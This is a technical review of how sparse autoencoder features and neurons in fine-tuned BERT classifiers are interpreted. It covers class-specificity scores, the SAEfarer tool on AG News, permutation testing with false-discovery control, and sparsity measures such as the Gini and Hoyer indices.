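Nadipalli reports a layer 12 feature for the food class that was strongly active on "Top Healthy Recipes For Weight Loss", especially on "recipes" and "healthy", and only sparsely active on "Fantastic Four Cast Handles Offensive Interview Like Pros". This compares domain words in a text that may be in-class with other words in an off-class text. Features A and B would both pass this test, with 2.0 against 0.0 and 2.0 against 0.1. The recipe headline could belong to the wellness class, so the feature might not be specific to food. A wellness headline without food words and a business story about a restaurant chain would have been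 much more informative.

The best pair of sentences in the paper, from IMDb, is "The plot was unpredictable and the acting was brilliant" and "The plot was predictable and the acting was terrible". A layer-12 feature was strongly active on the negative sentence but not on the positive one. If the activation extends to "plot" and "acting", which occur in both sentences, the feature probably follows the sentiment of the sentence rather than single words, though one pair is too few to establish this.

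Choosing features by variance favours this kind of result. If a feature has the same strength whenever it is active, its variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its activation rate. This is 0.19 for a feature active on a quarter of the texts and 0.01 for one active on 1%. The method therefore picks out broad features, which will often be class features once fine-tuning has separated the classes. The three chosen features make up 0.3% of each SAE, and the paper doesn't report how many of the rest follow domain words. It also includes no ablations, so we don't know whether the classifier uses any of these features. Interpreting a feature from a few sentences is also risky because BERT neurons that look meaningful on one dataset can look completely different on another.

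Another problem with the comparison between the base and fine-tuned models is that the layer-3 features seemed to change from prepositions to film vocabulary, which is odd if the hidden states barely changed. Nadipalli also averaged each dataset's hidden states at each layer and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' averages. The similarity was about 1.0 in the early layers, fell gradually, and dropped noticeably after layer 10.

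One explanation is that each model had its own SAE, so the features of the two models need not correspond. Training a second SAE on the base model from different random weights would show how much the features differ between SAEs even when the model is the same.

The other explanation is that the cosine misses real changes. If every hidden state is a vector that all texts share plus a smaller part that depends on the text, averaging over thousands of texts nearly cancels the smaller part. Fine-tuning could then rearrange that part completely and leave the cosine close to 1. However, Merchant and colleagues compared the similarities between individual tokens, which avoids this cancellation, and also found little change in the lower layers. The mismatch between SAEs is therefore the more likely explanation, and the reported shift at layer 3 is weak evidence that fine-tuning created domain-word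 features there.

The cosine fell most steeply for the news model. Nadipalli attributes this to the complexity of topic classification, but that explanation fits poorly with evidence that pre-training already teaches a model about topics. Text length could also matter. Fine-tuning is likely to change [CLS], and the [CLS] and separator tokens make up about a sixth of the tokens in a ten-word headline but under 1% in a long film review.

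### Single neurons and single words

One could also run these tests on neurons instead of SAE features. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) looked for a word that each neuron might stand for. They used BERT-base without fine-tuning and sampled 924 neurons, 77 from each layer. For each neuron, they started with a random vector in place of a word and adjusted it step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. They also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary.

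The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word produced 1.28, or 3% of that. The vectors' average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, so they did not resemble words. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. Their comparison with the optimised vectors doesn't quite establish this, because no real text can produce those vectors. A neuron with an activation of 1.28 on "medal" and zero on every other word would be a perfect word detector in practice, however strongly an artificial input activated it. They acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, like the meaningless images that can strongly activate a vision model.

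Baeumel and colleagues got more useful results from groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised an input for the whole group. With 10 neurons, the nearest word to the optimised input was never the original word. With 250 neurons it was the original word in 67% of cases, and with 450 in 65%. They suggest that BERT encodes a word in some 250 to 450 neurons. Choosing the neurons using the word itself makes success easier, yet 10 neurons were still not enough to recover the word. The inputs were single words without context, so the experiment can't show whether neurons follow topics. A crossed test on a single neuron will probably show small effects of many words and contexts, so it is likely to be more useful on directions or SAE features.

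### Whether SAEs favour topics or cue words

Two theoretical arguments differ on what kind of feature an SAE will find. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that SAE features are thematic components. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, which models each document as a mixture of topics, and replace its words with vectors.

In their model, a document embedding (one vector for a whole text) is a sum of contributions. To generate a contribution, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture and adds that topic's direction, multiplied by a random strength. Girrbach and Akata then assume that the contributions are many and small, that each topic has one exact direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding becomes $D = Wa$ plus noise, where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $a_k$ is the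 total strength of topic $k$. With suitable priors, the most probable strengths for a given embedding are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0$$

This is the L1 loss of an SAE. On this view, an SAE's decoder columns are topics, and its activations show how much of each topic a document contains. A similar derivation works for TopK.

But the same equation holds for any vector that is a sum of a few directions with positive strengths, whether or not those directions are topics. In the hidden state of a single token, they may stand for the word's spelling, part of speech or position. The argument is therefore most relevant to SAEs trained on one vector per text, such as [CLS]. Even there, Girrbach and Akata note that embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style, and that activation strengths don't always match a topic's importance.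 Token-level features need more filtering before they can serve as topics. *Model Directions, Not Words* uses a language model to remove irrelevant features, including low-level grammatical ones.

Girrbach and Akata trained SAEs with 3,072 features on embeddings of five text datasets, fitted a distribution of words to each feature, and merged the features into topics. To measure coherence, they asked a language model to find the odd word out among six words, five from one topic and one from another. With 50 topics, the model succeeded 54.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% on topics from the best competing method and 16.7% for guessing. However, their procedure removes stop words and uses a background distribution to absorb words that are common everywhere, so a feature for general words would be hard to recognise in the results.

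Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect cue words instead. They model a hidden state as a fixed direction for a cue, such as a word that recurs in most texts of a kind, plus a part that varies across $m$ dimensions because the same content can take many forms. The L1 penalty charges for each dimension separately, so the SAE keeps the cue and drops most of the rest. If the varying part has strength $b$, the expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

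$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 1, the limit is 48% for 16 dimensions and 0.3% for 144. The model assumes an ideal decoder and does not describe how training would produce one. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

Different predictions may apply at different layers of a fine-tuned classifier. In the lower layers, sports texts vary in many ways and words like "season" recur, so an SAE should favour the words. Near the top, fine-tuning has made the representations of texts in each class more similar, and four classes need only three dimensions. The topic is the stable direction there, so by the same argument an SAE should keep it. If this is right, repeating a crossed test at every layer should reveal mostly word features like A at the bottom and more topic features like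 B towards the top.

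## Measuring how specific a feature is to one class

A feature that responds to the topic of sport is rarely active on every Sports text and is sometimes active on texts from other classes. Researchers measure how specific such a feature is with many scores, which can rank the same features in opposite orders. To see what each score measures, suppose there are 4,000 texts, 1,000 from each class of AG News, and a feature is active on 240 Sports, 30 World, 20 Business and 10 Sci/Tech texts.

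### Scores based on counts

Precision is the share of the feature's active texts that belong to the class, here 240/300 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the class on which the feature is active, here 240/1,000 = 0.24. Lift is precision divided by the class's share of all texts (its base rate), here 0.80/0.25 = 3.2. A text that activates the feature is therefore 3.2 times as likely to be a Sports text as one picked at random. With four equal classes, lift can't exceed 4.

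A feature can have high precision for Sports even if it is inactive on most Sports texts, but its precision can't reach 1 if it is active on more texts than the class contains. Recall depends only on the texts in the class, so a feature that is active on every text has a recall of 1 for all four classes.

Mutual information measures how much one learns about the class from knowing whether the feature is active:

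$$I = \sum_{c}\sum_{a} p(c,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,a)}{p(c)\,p(a)}$$

Here $c$ is the class and $a$ is either "active" or "inactive". Identifying one of four equally common classes takes 2 bits, and the example feature provides 0.08 bits. Mutual information doesn't show whether a feature's activity indicates a class or its absence, so a feature that is active on everything except Sports has the same value as one that is active only on Sports.

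### Scores based on activation strength

The class-conditional mean activation is a feature's average activation over all texts of a class, counting texts that don't activate it as zero. Suppose the example feature averages 2.0 on the Sports texts that activate it and 0.5 on the texts from other classes that activate it. Its means are then 0.48 for Sports, 0.015 for World, 0.010 for Business and 0.005 for Sci/Tech. ClassifSAE assigns each feature to the class with the highest mean, so even a feature that is almost equally active on all four classes is assigned to one. The mean also doesn't distinguish a few strong activations from many weak ones, since ten texts at strength 20 add as much as 200 texts at strength 1.

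Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, turned these means into a class selectivity index, adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average of the other class means. The index is 0 if all the means are equal and 1 if the feature is active on only one class. The example feature gets (0.24 − 0.02)/(0.24 + 0.02) = 0.85 if we use activation rates instead of means. It gets 0.96 with means, because the feature also activates more weakly outside Sports.

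The formula assumes that activations are never negative, but BERT's neurons often have negative values. Class means of 0.3 and −0.2 would give an index of 5. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses absolute values in the denominator and compares the highest class mean with the mean over all classes, including the highest. On this scale, a feature active on only one of four classes gets 0.6 instead of 1, and the example feature gets 0.52 on activation rates. The index is also almost exactly 1 whenever the two means have opposite signs, however close to zero they are, which makes it unreliable for neurons in BERT's hidden states.

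The name "class selectivity index" can also refer to a different measure. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) computes its index from the labels of the images that activate a neuron most, which is closer to precision at a high threshold. Anyone reporting a class selectivity index should therefore give the formula.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids the problem of signs because it uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random Sports text has a higher activation than a random text from another class, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The example feature has an AUC of only about 0.61, because in 74% of such pairs both texts have an activation of zero. For sparse features, AUC therefore depends mostly on recall. AUC suits neurons and directions better because they have a different value for almost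 every text.

### Four features compared

The following table adds three more invented features to the example. The counts are for Sports, World, Business and Sci/Tech, and the scores are for Sports. Selectivity and AUC depend only on whether the feature is active.

| Feature | Active texts | Precision | Recall | Lift | Selectivity | AUC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
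| Example | 240, 30, 20, 10 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 3.2 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Broad | 900, 300, 150, 150 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Rare | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Two classes | 240, 240, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Precision, lift and selectivity rank the rare feature first, although it covers only four texts, while AUC and mutual information rank the broad feature first. The feature for two classes has more mutual information than the example feature because it rules out Business and Sci/Tech, even though it can't separate Sports from World. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) acknowledges that the selectivity index has a corresponding weakness, since it is low for a unit with some information about many classes.

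These disagreements also occur in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Units in the networks trained with it had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information, so the choice of score determines which networks appear to have more informative units.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared such scores on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on the 60 images that activated them most. Even high values on both scores can mislead. One unit had a selectivity index of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified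 butterfly images, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them (a recall of 0.05), and 72 didn't activate the unit at all.

Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection, such as informedness, which is recall minus the share of other texts (or images) on which the feature is active. For the example feature, it is 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.22. Informedness can also be misleading when a class is rare. The butterfly unit had an informedness of 0.82 at its best threshold, but about 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else. This matters much less with four classes of equal size, but it would matter for a spam filter if spam were rare.

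Two other approaches use more of the data than a single average or count. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues) compares SAE features with the original model's neurons using a score based on the Jensen–Shannon measure, which compares whole distributions of activations. For equally common classes, Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information between class and activation. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) rescales each SAE feature to a standard deviation of 1, takes the absolute difference between its means in two classes, and keeps the 16 to 256 features with the largest differences. An L1-penalized logistic regression then ranks these features.

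With Sports against everything else, the difference would be 1.45 for the broad feature, 0.84 for the example and 0.13 for the rare one. This order is sensible for predicting the class but poor for finding narrow features. The regression's penalty also tends to drop one of two features that carry the same information, so a feature may rank low only because the regression kept a similar one.

For most purposes, it's best to report how many texts in each class activate the feature. Readers can compute every count-based score from these numbers and see whether a precision of 1.00 comes from four texts or four hundred.

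### Why a feature may miss most of its class

Gale and colleagues suggest, as one reasonable standard, that a detector should have more hits than either misses or false alarms at some threshold. The example feature fails this standard because it is inactive on 760 of the 1,000 Sports texts, so its misses outnumber its hits. Whether this is a defect depends on which texts it misses.

Suppose a feature is active on 240 of 1,000 Sports texts, and 235 of those 240 are about basketball. If the class contains 260 basketball texts, the feature's recall is 0.90 for basketball but only 0.24 for Sports, because it detects a subtopic of a much wider category. SAEs with more features often split topics this way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco feature in the SAE with 1 million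 features corresponded to two features in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. Each of the eleven would have low recall for San Francisco, but that would not make it a worse feature.

Gaps in a feature's activity can come from feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on texts where a more specific one is active, because using one feature instead of two makes the description sparser. For example, a sports feature might be active on texts about football and tennis but not on those about swimming, which has its own feature. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may be active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

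A feature's precision and recall also depend on how many features the SAE allows to be active. For features that detect first letters, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that SAEs with few active features tend to produce high precision and low recall, while SAEs with many tend to produce the reverse. If the features in Kerrigan and colleagues' AG News SAE miss many texts, part of the reason may be that it has 8 active features per token. Any comparison of recall between features from two SAEs has to take this setting into account.

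*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests whether a feature misses texts that it should include. The researchers collected 15 text snippets that activate the feature and had a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it. They avoided written descriptions of the features because an overly broad description would make a good feature look insensitive. Human judges found 79% of the new snippets that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples. The figure for a control set of real examples was 83%, so poor imitations don't explain most of the failures.

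Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in a million-feature SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For 82 of them (6%), at most half of the new snippets activated the feature, and for 23, at most a fifth did. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. The share may be higher than 6% among SAE features in general, because the filters kept only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features and probably favoured simple ones.

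A good first test of the example feature is to run it on ten new basketball reports. If nine activate it, it is probably a basketball feature. If only three do, it misses much of even its own subtopic. Another useful check is to combine features. *SAEBench* adds a second feature to the first when this raises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by more than a set amount. The example feature has an F1 of 0.37, and adding a second feature that is active on 200 more Sports texts and 20 more texts from other classes would raise it to 0.58. The pair would cover Sports better than the first feature alone, but one would still have to read the texts to see whether the features represent two subtopics or whether one is a general feature and the other has absorbed part of it.

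### True labels and predicted labels

A feature's precision can be calculated from the texts' true labels or from the classifier's predictions. The true labels show how the feature relates to the subject of the texts, and the predictions show how it relates to the classifier's output. Gale and colleagues used only correctly classified images, so the labels and predictions always matched. When a classifier makes mistakes, comparing the two precision values can show which of the two the feature follows more closely.

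Suppose the classifier makes these predictions for the 300 texts that activate the example feature:

| True label | Predicted Sports | Predicted World | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 238 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Business | 3 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Sci/Tech | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The classifier labels 264 of the 300 texts on which the feature is active as Sports, so the feature's precision is 0.88 for the predicted label and 0.80 for the true one. Precision is higher for the predicted label because the classifier wrongly labels 26 of these texts as Sports and labels only 2 Sports texts as World. Most of the 26 are World texts. If the classifier labels only 25 World texts as Sports in the whole set of 4,000, and the feature is active on 22 of them, then the feature is a good candidate for explaining this mistake.

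The gap can be zero even when the classifier makes errors. If the classifier had also misclassified 26 of the Sports texts, both precisions would be 0.80, but it would be wrong on 17% of the texts that activate the feature. Looking at the whole table is therefore safer than looking at the gap alone.

Kerrigan and colleagues rank SAE features by such tables, known as confusion matrices. Their tool, SAEfarer, computes one for each feature from the texts that activate it. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the tool sorts the features by the share of their active texts with that combination. Either choice can also be "any", meaning every class, or "different", meaning every class except the other choice. For the example feature, the rankings would use these values:

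| Predicted | True | What the ranking finds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Any | Features on texts that the classifier calls Sports | 88.0% |
| Any | Sports | Features on Sports texts | 80.0% |
| Sports | World | Features on World texts misread as Sports | 7.3% |
| Sports | Different | Features on all texts wrongly called Sports | 8.7% |
| Different | Sports | Features on Sports texts that the classifier misses | 0.7% |
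| Any | Different | Features on errors of any kind | 9.3% |

World texts misread as Sports make up only 0.6% of all the texts, so 7.3% is a lift of about 12. Ranking by percentage can place rare features too high, since a feature active on a single misclassified text would score 100% and come first. Requiring each feature to be active on a minimum number of texts, such as 30, avoids this.

The classifier also makes few errors on the training texts because it was trained on their labels, so comparing true and predicted labels is much more useful on held-out texts.

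### SAEfarer on AG News

Kerrigan and colleagues applied SAEfarer to a publicly available BERT classifier for AG News. Capital One's *SAEfarer*, which summarises an earlier version of the work, describes the software as an open-source prototype. The software runs in a notebook, a document that mixes code and results. It shows a feature's strongest examples next to its confusion matrix and plots the classifier's average probability for each class at different strengths of the feature.

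The main example is a feature for the statistics of sporting events. Most of the texts that activate it are Sports articles that the model classifies correctly, and the average probability of Sports is high at every activation strength. This is good evidence that even weak activations are specific to Sports. It is only weak evidence about the feature's effect, because a good classifier gives Sports a high probability on almost any sports report.

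One feature is associated with Sci/Tech articles misclassified as Business. The tool colours its confusion matrix by how much the predictions on texts that activate the feature differ from those on the whole dataset, which corrects for how common the mistake is overall. Kerrigan and colleagues don't state what the feature stands for. Some participants in their pilot study, judging by the snippets on screen, thought the model's confusion was reasonable for features with high error rates. They couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong, because the tool didn't show the whole article.

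Texts that activate a feature strongly usually have more in common than texts that activate it weakly. For one feature, the strongest activations were on words like "weapons" and "bombs" in texts about nuclear arms. Weaker activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, were on texts about troops in Afghanistan, a threat from Pakistan and a prime minister's return to politics. Kerrigan and colleagues describe these texts as about international conflict more broadly. The feature was still specific to its class at these weaker activations, since all six weak examples are World texts, as are five of the six strong ones.

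The Space Shuttle feature became less specific in both respects. Its six strongest examples are all Sci/Tech. Of the six between 1.94 and 2.82, two are World: the story with the verb "shuttled" and one about SpaceShipOne, a privately built spacecraft. The second fits the feature's subject but still counts as a false alarm for Sci/Tech. Another weak example compares something to the USS Enterprise. Kerrigan and colleagues take this to be the aircraft carrier, but in a Sci/Tech article it could well be the starship from Star Trek, which is another reason to read the whole text.

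Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones were on other bridges and tourist attractions. When Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations per feature, strong activations matched the proposed meaning much better than weak ones. Weak activations may reflect the model's uncertainty, a related idea, interference between features, an imperfect SAE, or a slightly wrong label for the feature. Templeton and colleagues worry little about very weak activations because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model.

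For a classifier, precision is worth reporting at several thresholds. If the example feature is active above 1.0 on 150 Sports texts and 6 others, raising the threshold to 1.0 increases precision from 0.80 to 0.96 and lowers recall from 0.24 to 0.15. A label based on the strongest activations would describe only those 156 texts, so it shouldn't be applied to all 300 texts that activate the feature.

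The five PhD students in the pilot study each spent two hours on a video call, which included a tutorial, practice with another model, and then half an hour on AG News. They generally found the confusion-matrix rankings clear and helpful, but found ranking by error rate less obvious. Several wanted to see all the features active on one text, or to find groups of features that are active together. They also had trouble reproducing activations. In some cases, this was because a snippet's hidden states also depend on the rest of the article, so pasting the snippet alone into the test box can give different activations.

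The students rated the tool's ease of use at an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". The study did not test whether their conclusions about the classifier were correct, so it is weak evidence that the rankings lead people to real causes of errors.

Kerrigan and colleagues note that professionals may work differently from PhD students, and that the study didn't cover long-term use on people's own models. They also point out that the rankings weight weak and strong activations equally. Giving more weight to strong activations would help with features like the one for the Space Shuttle, but would probably change little for the nuclear one.

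### Testing thousands of features

An SAE with 6,144 features will contain some that look specific to one class by chance. Suppose a feature is active on four texts picked without regard to class. The probability that all four come from the same class is about 1.6%. If all 6,144 features were like this, about 96 would have a precision of 1.00 for some class.

Choosing the best features and measuring them on the same texts also exaggerates the results. If 500 features each have a true precision of 0.6 and are each active on ten texts, about 23 of them will have a measured precision of at least 0.9 by luck. Choosing the threshold, the class and the shortlist of features on one set of texts and computing the reported scores on another avoids this problem. Zero is a natural starting threshold for an SAE feature's activation, but neurons have no such cut-off, so choosing their threshold needs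 more care.

A permutation test measures how large a score would be if the feature had no connection with the class. It shuffles the labels among the texts, recomputes the score, and repeats this $K$ times. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T^{(r)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T^{(r)}$ is the score after shuffle $r$. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator prevents a p-value of exactly zero. Labels should be shuffled between whole texts, since all tokens in a text have the same label. For the example feature, shuffling would give an average of 75 active Sports texts, with a standard deviation of about 7. The real number, 240, is 23 standard deviations above that average. When the score is a simple count and the class is fixed in advance, Fisher's exact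 test gives the p-value without shuffling.

With thousands of features, a cut-off of 0.05 would let through hundreds of chance results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among all findings to $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $j$ at which

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the features up to that rank. With $m$ = 6,144 and $q$ = 0.05, a single feature standing out from the rest would need a p-value of 0.000008. But 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001, so nothing passes unless at least 123 features reach that minimum. A lone feature would need about 123,000 shuffles.

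*SeqMaestro* (2026), a method for finding interpretable features of nucleotide sequences, ranks each feature's activations once and then computes the AUC of every feature under every shuffle with one matrix multiplication. For 4,000 texts, 6,144 features and 1,000 shuffles, this requires about 25 billion multiplications, which take seconds on a graphics card.

Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the features are independent or positively related. *SeqMaestro* also reports the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows any kind of dependence but makes the cut-off about nine times stricter for 6,144 features. The Westfall–Young method controls the chance of even one false finding. It uses the same shuffled labels for all features, records the smallest p-value in each shuffle, and compares each feature's p-value under the true labels with these minima. This accounts for features that tend to be active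 together. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for a shortlist that will be tested further, and Westfall–Young for a claim about one particular feature.

More shuffles don't help the rarest features. With four active texts, the p-value for Sports can't fall below about 0.004, however many shuffles are run. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) discusses a remedy for tests with little data, in which each real score is compared with the shuffled scores from all the tests. For SAE features, it would be better to pool only those with similar activation rates, so that their scores are comparable. A precision of 1.00 is common by chance with four active texts and practically impossible with 300.

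A feature can have a small p-value without being specific to one class. If the example feature were active on 300 texts, 100 of them Sports texts, its p-value would be well below 0.001, but its precision would be only 0.33. Even untrained networks can produce significant results. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated 14 networks of neurons with random connections and compared each cell's AUC with values from shuffled labels. Between 14% and 82% of the cells in a network were significantly selective, though on average their AUC was only about 0.04 away from 0.5. A class-specific feature should therefore also meet a minimum precision or lift, set before looking at the held-out texts.

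Shuffling class labels doesn't show why a feature is selective. If a feature counts as active when any token activates it, and Sports texts are longer, it may be active on more Sports texts just because they have more tokens. Shuffling labels only among texts of similar length controls for this.

Precision and lift depend on class sizes, which are equal in AG News but not in most datasets. Suppose there are 9,000 World texts instead of 1,000, and the example feature is still active on 3% of them. Precision for Sports falls from 0.80 to 0.44, while lift rises from 3.2 to 5.3 because Sports is now a smaller share of the texts. The index of Morcos and colleagues stays at 0.85 because it gives every class equal weight. The version that Gale and colleagues use falls to 0.80 because it pools all texts outside the class.

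Balanced precision avoids the problem by dividing the activation rate on Sports by the sum of the rates on all classes, which gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.80 in both datasets. Ordinary precision is still the right score for predicting what fraction of the texts that activate the feature will be about Sports in a real stream of news. When the labels are the classifier's predictions, the base rate is the share of texts that the classifier assigns to the class, and these shares can differ between classes even in a balanced dataset.

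**Overlapping classes.** All these scores treat the labels as correct and the classes as separate. Gale and colleagues looked at units for buses. ImageNet, AlexNet's training dataset, has separate classes for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses, so a unit that detected buses perfectly would have a precision of about one third for each class. A feature for technology companies has the same problem with Business and Sci/Tech, so it should also get a score for the two classes combined.

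Reading the texts outside the class can settle many of these cases. The example feature has only 60 such texts, and reading them takes less than an hour. If 25 of the 30 World texts are about the Olympics, precision for the subject of sport is 265/300 = 0.88, and some of the 22 World texts that the classifier assigned to Sports may not be mistakes. Whoever judges the texts should not see the labels or the activations, and the texts should be mixed with others on which the feature is inactive. Otherwise it is easy to find some sport in every text where finding it would make the feature look better.

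## Measuring sparsity

A classifier's features may be called sparse because few are active on each token, because each is active on few texts, or because a few are enough to predict a class. Any of these can be true without the others. The final [CLS] state has 768 neurons, and nearly all are nonzero on every text, but one of them might separate Sports from the other classes quite well. In an SAE with eight active features per token, the Sports class might instead be split into 300 narrow features, none of which predicts it well.

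| Claim | Measure | What determines it in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Few features are active on each token | L0, the number of nonzero activations | The researcher's choice of $k$ |
| Each feature is active on few texts | Activation rate over texts | Partly $k$, partly the hidden states and the length of the texts |
| A few features predict the class | Score of a probe that may use only a few features | The hidden states, the labels and the SAE's training |

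### Graded activations

L0 counts an activation of 0.001 the same as an activation of 5. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) describes it as unsuitable for noisy data for this reason. Counting only values above a threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold. Neuron activations are almost never exactly zero, so an index that accounts for the strength of each activation is better for them.

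The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, sorts the $N$ activations from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)}$ to $c_{(N)}$, and computes

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(i)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N - i + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

The Hoyer index compares the sum of the activations with the square root of their summed squares:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_j c_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

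Both are 0 when all activations are equal. When only one is nonzero, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is $1 - 1/N$.

| Activations | Nonzero | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 1, 2.8 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.656 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.735 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 1, 3 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.569 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 1 |

The second and third rows are nearly the same, but their L0 differs by a factor of two. The fourth row repeats the values in the third, which leaves Gini unchanged but lowers Hoyer. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements. For example, multiplying all values by a constant should not change the measured sparsity, and adding a zero should increase it. Only Gini met all six. Hoyer failed only the requirement that repeating the values should not change the result, so Hoyer values for a feature's activations on 4,000 texts are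 not comparable with those on 7,600 texts.

Both indices use absolute values, so a neuron that stays near −3 on most texts and rises to 0 on Sports texts will look active everywhere except on Sports. Subtracting the neuron's median first gives values near 0 on most texts and 3 on Sports, which is probably what the researcher wants to measure.

For an SAE feature active on a share $r$ of the texts, the Gini index across all texts equals $1 - r + r\,G_{\text{active}}$, where $G_{\text{active}}$ is the index for the active texts alone. The overall index can't be lower than $1 - r$, so a high value may only reflect the feature's rarity. The same formula applies across the features on one token, with $r$ as the share of features that are active. If 8 of 6,144 features are active, the Gini index is at least 0.9987 whatever the SAE has learned.

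### What the SAE's design fixes

The AG News SAE of Kerrigan and colleagues is designed to activate eight of its 6,144 features on each token, so each feature activates on an average of 0.13% of tokens. This average would be the same if BERT had random weights or the SAE had learned nothing, as long as eight activations were positive on each token. An L1 penalty and the activation-rate penalty in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* also impose part of the sparsity in models trained with them.

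Several other quantities are free to vary, and these can be findings.

SAEs with the same average activation rate of 0.13% can differ widely in how that activity is spread across features. If ten features are each active on 30% of tokens, they account for three of the eight active features on an average token, and the other 6,134 features have an average rate of 0.08%. SAEfarer shows the spread in a histogram of activation rates over texts. It uses a logarithmic scale because a linear one would put rates of 0.01% and 1% in the same bar. The Gini coefficient summarises the spread in one number. It is 0 if all features are equally common, 0.37 in the example with ten broad features (if the rest are equally common), and 0.5 if half the features are dead and the others are equally common.

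**Differences between classes.** TopK fixes the number of active features per token, but the number of distinct features per text can still differ between classes. With k = 8, a 44-token item has 352 activations. If these come from 150 features in a typical Sports item and 200 in a typical Business item, the same features recur more often within Sports items. The comparison should use items of similar length. With an L1 or BatchTopK SAE, the number of active features per token can also differ between classes.

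One way to measure sparsity is to train SAEs with $k$ = 4, 8, 16 and 32 active features and record the share of variance that each explains. If four active features explain as much as 32 do, the hidden states have a short description. This could also happen because the states vary in only a few dimensions, as they may at the top of a four-class classifier. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, can help check for this. If three principal components reconstruct the states as well as an SAE with three active features, the states are low-dimensional, and the SAE's result is not evidence of sparsity.

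**Comparison with the base model.** If an SAE with $k$ = 8 explains 90% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's states, but the base model needs $k$ = 20 to reach 90%, fine-tuning has made the states easier to describe with few features. The two SAEs need the same width, architecture and training tokens, and each error should be divided by the variance of that model's own states. Architecture matters because an L1 SAE can explain less variance than a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features, as in the comparison on image embeddings. Training each SAE from several random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

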